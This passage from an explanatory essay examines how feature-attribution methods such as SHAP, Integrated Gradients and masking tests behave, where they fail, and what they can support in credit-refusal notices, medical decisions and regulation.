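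In the paper's illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. Replacing the other words instead gives 0.61, which preserves 39%. The win rate for the same explanation falls from 92% to 68%.

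They tested seven language models on four tasks, using explanations based on attention weights and on gradients. A few results show the range.

| Model, task and type of explanation | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical inference, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, logical inference, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
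| Qwen 2.5, logical inference, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In the first two rows, attention is slightly better than gradients under deletion and far worse under replacement. Such reversals were not typical. On short texts, the median gap between deletion and replacement was only 1.7 percentage points. But in 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between them moved an attention-based explanation across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

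With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations had win rates below 50%, and most of those 18 were based on gradients. Three of the 18 were within two percentage points of 50%, so not all were meaningfully worse than random. The worst ranked function words at the start of the text above the words that mattered.

Some tests use "soft" masks, which keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do better on these tests because its scores are higher overall, which keeps more of the text. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them half those scores. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps two words on average and the second keeps one. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every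 score to a power, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. With this correction, no method was consistently best at preserving predictions. The correction equalizes the amount of masking but doesn't make it more realistic, since the masked words still become zero vectors, one of the weaker options in the earlier tests on BERT.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) would rule out many such tests. It defines an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effect of changing the input and the model was trained on changes of that kind.

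### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers still regularly use the deletion and insertion tests behind DiffID. An explanation scores well on deletion if the model's confidence falls steeply when the top-ranked features are removed first, and on insertion if confidence rises steeply when they are restored first. *DEX-AR* (2026), for example, uses both tests to evaluate explanations of models that combine images and text, filling masked pixels with the average pixel value.

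Missingness bias affects both tests. In the made-up tumour model, blacking out the first eight patches in an attribution's ranking would cut the predicted probability from 98% to 50% even if the attribution ranked the tumour last. The black patches alone cause this drop, which makes the attribution look accurate.

A replacement value can also favour one class. If a model detects machine faults from vibration, replacing readings with zero makes any machine look quiet. A deletion test may then score explanations of "faulty" predictions too high and explanations of "normal" ones too low. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) investigates such effects.

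Picard and colleagues, in a 2024 manuscript made public in December 2025, show that the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. For example, the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 5 for the input (3, 1). The table shows the output after zero, one and two steps of a deletion test.

| Order of removal | Replace each feature with 0 | Lower each feature by 0.5 |
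|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 4.5, 3.5 |
| x₂ first | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 4, 3.5 |

Even on this model, which is simple enough to understand completely, which methods score well depends on how the test changes the features. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value, 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so methods that rank by this product score well, such as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Lowering each feature by the same amount changes the output in proportion to the feature's weight alone, so methods that rank by the plain gradient score well.

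Picard and colleagues prove the general result for masking with zeros and with added random noise. Their noise is always positive, which raises the output wherever a weight is positive, so the best order for noise is the reverse of the one they state. The conclusion still holds despite this error, because the best order depends only on the weights, not on the feature values.

They then evaluated more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 replacements, including plain colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion test's ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement. The insertion test's ranking was steadier, but about 80% of its score came from images that, as represented by the network, were very unlike the training data. The ranking may therefore be steadier because it reflects how quickly each method restores a recognisable image.

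A good replacement should remove information and keep the image realistic. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by how far the network's logits fell, and realism by the distance between the network's internal representation of the masked image and that of its nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information produced less realistic images.

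One proposal is to generate a replacement image for each network that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This image gave a better compromise than the other replacements but didn't remove the conflict. Falling logits are also an imperfect measure of lost information, since a mask that merely confuses the network can lower them.

### Subtracting one test from the other

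Blücher and colleagues tried to make the tests less dependent on the replacement. They combined five replacements, four numbers of segments and two networks into 40 ways of masking, and used each one to rank the same attribution methods on 100 photographs. Removing the highest-ranked segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the lowest-ranked first produced 23. Someone promoting one method could therefore search for a test that favours it. With the masks that disturbed the networks most, a random ordering of the segments beat established methods.

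They fix this by subtracting one result from the other, as DiffID does. The score is the average confidence when the least important segments are removed first, minus the average when the most important are removed first.

Suppose the masks are so disruptive that removing segments in random order leaves an average confidence of 0.2. A perfect explanation can then improve on random order by at most 0.2 when the most important segments are removed first, and by at most 0.8 when the least important are removed first. If gentler masks raise the random-order average to 0.7, the limits become 0.7 and 0.3. They add up to 1 in both cases, so the combined score is less sensitive to how disruptive the masks are.

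This reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements mostly involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Shapley values did best, scoring 0.47 with a fill based on the surrounding pixels. They scored higher when they used the same replacement as the test, but even with the least suitable replacement they scored 0.40, compared with 0.23 for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

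Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and the rankings still changed. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to their use of harsher replacements, which that study lacked. Subtraction therefore helps for a limited range of masks, and even stable rankings could all be wrong in the same way.

### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution in 2018, called remove-and-retrain. It masks the features that an attribution method ranks highest throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the masked data and measures how much accuracy drops. Masked inputs should then no longer fall outside the model's training distribution.

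The objection is that this evaluates a different model. In the copied-feature example, the model uses only x₁, so an attribution that describes the model gives x₁ all the credit. A model retrained without x₁ learns to use the copy and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution appears worthless. The test measures whether the data contain a substitute for a feature. This matters when choosing what data to collect, but it doesn't show what the original model used.

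The new model can also learn from the masks. If an attribution method outlines birds precisely, the blank areas will be bird-shaped, and the new model can recognise birds by their shape. A more precise outline therefore leads to a smaller loss of accuracy, which makes the method look worse.

Hase and colleagues add that remove-and-retrain can only judge large sets of explanations together, so a patient or loan applicant can't use it to check whether a particular explanation is sound. They instead train a model once on randomly masked inputs, before anyone explains it, so the test can evaluate the same model that is in use.

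Training on masked text also lowered the scores of many explanations. Comprehensiveness, one of these scores, measures how far a model's confidence falls when the words an explanation selects are removed. For explanations found by random search, it was up to 24 points lower in the models trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues explain that words whose removal causes an extreme prediction are easier to find when the model has not been trained on masked text. Some of the apparent quality of explanations for ordinary models may therefore come from the masking.

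### What a masking test can establish

A large fall in confidence is weak evidence by itself, because removing almost anything can cause one. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw scores with win rates against random selections in 120 tests on the reasoning steps of language models. The two measures disagreed in 53 tests, and in 49 of those the raw score was favourable but the win rate wasn't. Human judgement isn't a reliable substitute. On one of their tasks, an explanation's overlap with the words people had marked as important barely correlated with its win rate.

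A masking test is more convincing when an attribution beats random selections of the same size under several kinds of replacement. In four cases where an explanation had chosen "a" over words such as "gorgeous", both of Basu and Chakraborty's methods gave the explanation a win rate of zero. If the methods disagree, the result depends on the mask, and a researcher should report both figures. Artificial data provide another check because the researcher decides which features matter. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses such data to compare masking tests with known answers.

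For a particular model, users can estimate the bias by masking areas they know to be irrelevant. If covering the corners of a brain scan changes the diagnosis as often as covering the tumour, the masks are too disruptive for the test to be useful.

Like DiffID, a deletion test uses only the ranking of features, so even a well-designed one can't show whether a feature contributed 20 points of risk or 40.

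The results are easiest to interpret when the mask represents something that really happens. If a hospital's monitor records zero whenever a sensor comes loose, replacing a reading with zero measures how the model will respond to a patient's loose sensor, even if that response is a bad one.

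## What attributions can support in lending, medicine and other high-stakes uses

A lender may tell a refused applicant that a high card balance was the main reason, and a doctor may order a test because an explanation ranked a patient's lactate first. Both have gone from an attribution to a decision. That step is sound only if four things are true:

1. The attribution correctly describes the model that made the prediction.
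2. It would stay roughly the same under other settings that an analyst could reasonably have chosen.
3. It answers the question that the applicant, patient or regulator asked.
4. Acting on it would change the outcome in the expected direction.

An attribution can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. In the credit model, the protective factor's Shapley value of −1/3 is exact for that model with an all-zero baseline and three separate columns. But the value becomes 0 when an analyst groups the past-due measures. Setting the protective factor to zero also doesn't change the prediction.

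### Changing the tool, the background or the model

Different tools often rank the features behind the same prediction differently, as in the study by Krishna and colleagues (2022) that Sarpong and Commey cite. The tools make different comparisons, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them is wrong. But someone who tries several tools can often choose which ranking to publish.

A single summary of disagreement between runs can also hide a change in the reason given to an applicant. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe work by Hwang and colleagues in which attributions barely changed in size between runs but the top-ranked feature changed often. If the top two features have attributions of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change can reverse their order and change the stated reason.

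*The Attribution Impossibility* compares two sources of variation, using 30 measurements of cells from breast tumours as features, which form 435 pairs. A pair counts as unstable if its two features swap order of importance in more than 10% of runs.

| What changed between the 20 runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's background sample of 50 rows, with one fixed network | 47 (11%) |
| KernelSHAP's background sample of 200 rows, with one fixed network | 18 (4%) |
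| The network, trained again each time | 380 (87%) |

On these data, drawing a new random background mattered much less than retraining. Part of the 87% probably comes from using different test cases in each run. For boosted trees, using the same training and test data every time reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

Switching to permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time, wouldn't have helped much. Of 180 pairs that were unstable with TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable with permutation importance.

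### Why no ranking suits every retrained model

Suppose two models predict default equally well, but one relies more on the number of late payments and the other on the amount owed. A lender can't publish a single ranking that places one of these features above the other and fits both models.

That is the whole proof behind *The Attribution Impossibility*, which shows that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the attributions add up to the right total. The proof applies to any attribution method and requires only that two such models exist. They usually do when features are collinear (strongly correlated) and about equally useful.

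To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. The paper's introduction presents this as the share of datasets where the most important feature changes, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. The problem affected 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

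Correlation alone isn't enough to make the ranking of two features unstable. In the survey, a dataset of 32,581 loans had three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs. For example, a person's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age counted about three times as much, so retraining never swapped their order.

Gradient boosting, the method behind most of these models, can worsen the imbalance between similar features. It builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on late payments, it accounts for part of a pattern that the amount owed could have explained equally well. Caraker and colleagues find that later trees then tend to favour the same feature.

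Training a bigger model doesn't stop feature rankings from changing between runs. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, agreement between rankings from repeated runs was 0.958 for the usual single model and 0.938 for a model with about 15,000 trees. Averaging over independently trained models raised it to about 0.977.

The size of the effect is less certain. A simple formula in *The Attribution Impossibility*, 1/(1 − ρ²), predicts that at a correlation ρ of 0.9, the favoured feature appears in 5.3 times as many splits as the other correlated feature. In the experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

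Instability across retrained models undermines claims about borrowers in general, but it doesn't make an explanation of the model in use wrong. A lender could therefore fairly argue that the instability doesn't matter to a refused applicant, who wants to know why one particular model refused the loan.

### Legal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules that implement the act, known as Regulation B. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applies this duty to lenders however complex their models are.

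According to the CFPB circular, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations such as SHAP only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, but it didn't forbid their use.

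A second CFPB circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), added that a lender can't rely on the checklist in the official sample forms when none of the listed reasons is the real one.

The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars, among 67 guidance documents listed in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It cited compliance costs and its plans to reduce enforcement, and didn't specifically criticize either circular. The withdrawal doesn't remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act.

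Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a new circular with the same message in May 2026. Its supposed number, 2026-03, is suspiciously close to the withdrawn circular's number, 2022-03, so a lender should confirm that the new circular exists before relying on it.

The CFPB has also changed Regulation B. According to KPMG (2026), the agency now holds that the Act doesn't cover practices that unintentionally harm a protected group. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges a rule of 22 April 2026 that amended the regulation. Separately, Popoola and Sheppard's *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that post-hoc explanations can fail to show a model's use of a sensitive feature.

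Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" to people seriously affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it is unclear whether a list of attributions is enough. Article 13 requires the makers of such systems to disclose known circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that unstable rankings are one of those circumstances, but this is the paper's own interpretation of the law.

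### One refusal with several main reasons

An accurate reason still depends on a comparison, even for a very simple model. Suppose a lender calculates a risk score by adding

- 4 points for each late payment
- 1 point for each $100 overdue
- 0.2 points for each percent of the card limit in use

and subtracting 1 point for each year of credit history. It refuses anyone who scores above 13. An applicant has two late payments, $500 overdue, a card balance at 60% of the limit and four years of history, for a score of 21.

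The table shows the average applicant in three possible comparison groups, with the attributions for this applicant in brackets.

| Comparison group | Late payments | Amount overdue | Card balance | Years of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.5 (+2) | $150 (+3.5) | 35% (**+5**) | 7 (+3) |
| All approved applicants | 0.25 (**+7**) | $50 (+4.5) | 30% (+6) | 8 (+4) |
| Applicants who were only just approved | 1.75 (+1) | $350 (+1.5) | 55% (+1) | 9 (**+5**) |

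The main reason for the refusal is the card balance, the late payments or the short credit history, depending on which group the applicant is compared with. Because the score is linear, SHAP with marginal replacement, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give these same figures when the baseline is the group's average.

Grouping can change the reason again. If the lender combines late payments and the amount overdue into "past-due debt", that group gets 5.5 points in the first row, more than the card balance.

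US rules don't settle which comparison is right. The official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted comparisons with all applicants and with those who only just passed, and here the two give different main reasons. A lender that chose the background after seeing the results could pick the more convenient reason.

The applicant can't learn how to get the loan from any of the three main reasons. The score has to fall by 8 points. Paying the overdue $500 takes off 5, and reducing the card balance from 60% to 45% takes off 3, so the applicant needs to do both. Waiting for a longer credit history would take eight years.

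Retraining a model can also change the main reason given for a refusal. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, five correlated kinds of income and 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which model produced it. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. An applicant who is told "salary" one year and "bonus" the next could reasonably think that the lender had changed its policy.

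### Same attribution, opposite advice

A positive attribution doesn't necessarily mean that reducing the feature would reduce the output, though people often read it that way. The three models below calculate risk points from a single feature, the number of card accounts. The applicant has four accounts and the baseline is zero.

| Accounts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
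| Model A | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | +10 |
| Model B | 0 | 8 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | +10 |
| Model C | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output for the applicant minus the output for the baseline. Models A and B therefore have the same attribution, but closing an account lowers the risk by 2.5 points in A and raises it by 3 in B. Opening or closing an account has the same effect in models A and C, yet their attributions are +10 and 0.

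*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen for any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear in the paper's sense if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, while LIME isn't complete.

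The theorem applies to someone who sees only a feature's attribution and must choose between two descriptions of the model's behavior near the explained input, such as "rising" and "falling". Any rule for choosing has a success rate for each kind of model, and in the worst case the two rates add up to at most 100%. Guessing does equally well, since always answering "rising" is right for 100% of rising models and 0% of falling ones.

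The result has two main conditions. The baseline or background data must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and the family of possible models must be flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so grouping doesn't avoid it.

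The theorem shows that an attribution method can't reveal how a model responds to small changes just by being complete and linear. *The Attribution Impossibility* misdescribes it as a proof that no method can have both properties, but SHAP has both.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that a typical attribution is no better than random guessing. But errors can be common even in simple models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with background values that average 0 and whose squares average 1/2. The attribution is a/2 − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2, but the output rises with x at that point if a is above 1/2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 1/2 and 2, which is about 29% of models if a comes from a standard normal distribution.

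Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether attributions could predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

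SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel. The LIME result doesn't apply to the LIME library's default sampling for tabular data, because Bilodeau and colleagues drew samples close to the explained input, while the library draws them from across the training data.

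In a linear model, attributions do show how changing a feature would change the score. In the loan example, moving the card balance to the average of all applicants lowers the score by 5, which is exactly its attribution. In any model that has gradients, they are reliable for very small changes.

For larger changes, the user can run the model again with the new value. One run is enough to answer an applicant who asks, "What if I closed this account?" Testing every possible change takes many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, even with a known limit on how fast the output can change.

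### Attributions in medicine

Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules for cancer trials matter. They concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how well patients survived under the treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this conclusion as an example of an unsafe inference.

Suppose adding rule A to a trial lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 when it is the only rule, but raises the ratio by 0.1 when the trial also uses rule B. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so rule A gets zero. Yet dropping rule A from a trial that uses both would lower the hazard ratio by 0.1. The theorem doesn't formally cover this example, because it assumes features that can take many values and an eligibility rule is either on or off. Recalculating the hazard ratio without the rule checks its effect directly.

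Rankings of medical measurements can also be hard to replicate. In the breast-tumour data, the largest perimeters and largest areas of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that their order of importance reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, although published studies had treated the order as stable. In a separate check, six of nine health-related datasets had at least one unstable pair of features.

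A researcher can avoid this by making a broader claim. Perimeter and area both measure the size of the nuclei, so the researcher could report that size matters without saying which measurement matters more.

Using an attribution to choose a treatment also requires assuming that the feature affects the patient's real risk. If an attribution assigns a large share of a patient's predicted risk to high lactate, entering a lower lactate value might reduce the prediction. But a drug that lowers lactate might not reduce the real risk, because lactate may be a sign of the illness instead of its cause. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state those assumptions.

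### The case for using attributions

Attributions are easier to defend as leads to investigate than as conclusions. In LIME's example of the messages about religion, a developer who saw "Host" and "NNTP" near the top could notice something odd, delete the words and see the prediction change, without needing exact coefficients.

A misleading attribution does little harm in this kind of work, because the next test will expose it. A missed problem is more serious, because a developer who sees nothing odd may not test further. A clean explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, though a strange one can be a good reason to investigate.

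Stating the comparison also lets other people check the explanation. "Your card balance was the main reason" is hard to dispute, but if the lender says the balance "added 5 points compared with the average of all applicants", an auditor can look up the average, rerun the model and recalculate the figure. The applicant can also spot the mistake if the lender used the wrong balance, which is one purpose of giving reasons.

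A rough answer is enough for some purposes. A bank that wants to know whether payment history affects its model's output more than the applicant's phone type does may get the same answer from every tool and background it tries. The objections above are strongest for close rankings, individual columns and advice about what to change.

### A checklist for reports

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They organise the methods by five choices that researchers often leave unstated.

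| Choice | Question it answers | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP's background data |
| Path | Which route leads from the baseline to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
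| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | DeepLIFT |

For the refused loan, a useful statement would be "SHAP with marginal replacement, compared with all applicants from the past year, in points of the risk score." The lender should also say whether it combined late payments with the amount overdue into a single feature, because the five choices don't cover what counts as one feature.

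*The Attribution Impossibility* also suggests that a report name any correlated features, estimate how often retraining reverses their importance ranking, describe them as interchangeable, and then give the group's total attribution.

Reporting the background makes a result repeatable and lets readers see what it depends on, but it can't correct a poor comparison. The lender should still choose both the background and the groups before calculating any attributions.

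### Averaging over many models

If retraining changes which of two features ranks higher, an analyst can train many models and average their attributions. DASH, a version of this method by Caraker and colleagues, trains 200 boosted-tree models with random settings and lets each tree use only 10% to 50% of the columns, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group. It discards models that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that differ from one another, and averages their SHAP values.

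On the breast-tumour data, this raised the agreement between rankings from 0.376 to 0.925. Much of the benefit comes from averaging alone. Averaging across models of the same kind, trained with different random seeds, raised agreement to about 0.86 and matched the full procedure on the artificial data.

The number of models needed to rank two features depends on how close they are in importance. If their average importance differs by Δ, and the difference varies between models with standard deviation σ, it takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models to keep the risk of reversing their order to 5%. If Δ is one fifth of σ, that is 68 models. If the features are equally important, no number of models is enough, and the right result is a tie.

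*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging over at least 25 models, but its test on nuclear perimeter and area gives limited support for averages that small. The order of the two features reversed 45% of the time with single models and still 30% of the time with averages of 25. It never reversed with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they had only one such average.

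Averaging also changes what the attribution describes. The researchers recommend averaging for notices to refused applicants but leave the lender's own model unchanged. A notice could then list "salary" as the main reason when the model the lender used to refuse the loan relied mostly on "bonus". That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to describe the factors the lender actually considered.

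Averaging several models' SHAP values for each case, computed with the same background data, gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages their outputs. If a lender scored applicants with this averaged model, the averaged SHAP values would explain the model that made the decision. But the lender would have to run and maintain every model, and the choice of background data would still affect the reasons.

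### Models that people can read directly

A lender can use a model whose workings are visible instead of explaining a complicated one. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as how well a person can predict, check or change a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The four-part loan score is highly interpretable by this definition, because anyone can calculate a score by hand and see what each change would do. The lender therefore doesn't have to guess how the model behaves for inputs close to an applicant's.

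This works best when each column means something to a person. People can understand a short formula over late payments and debt, but not one over the pixels of a chest X-ray, however simple its arithmetic.

A readable model can also be an arbitrary choice among several. Lasso produces short formulas, but a small change in the data can alter which correlated features it keeps. A bank could publish a formula based on salary one year and an equally accurate one based on bonus the next.

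A model's readability also doesn't determine which reason to give. The loan score is completely transparent, but it still produced three different main reasons for the same refusal. The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with and tell the applicant which comparison it used.
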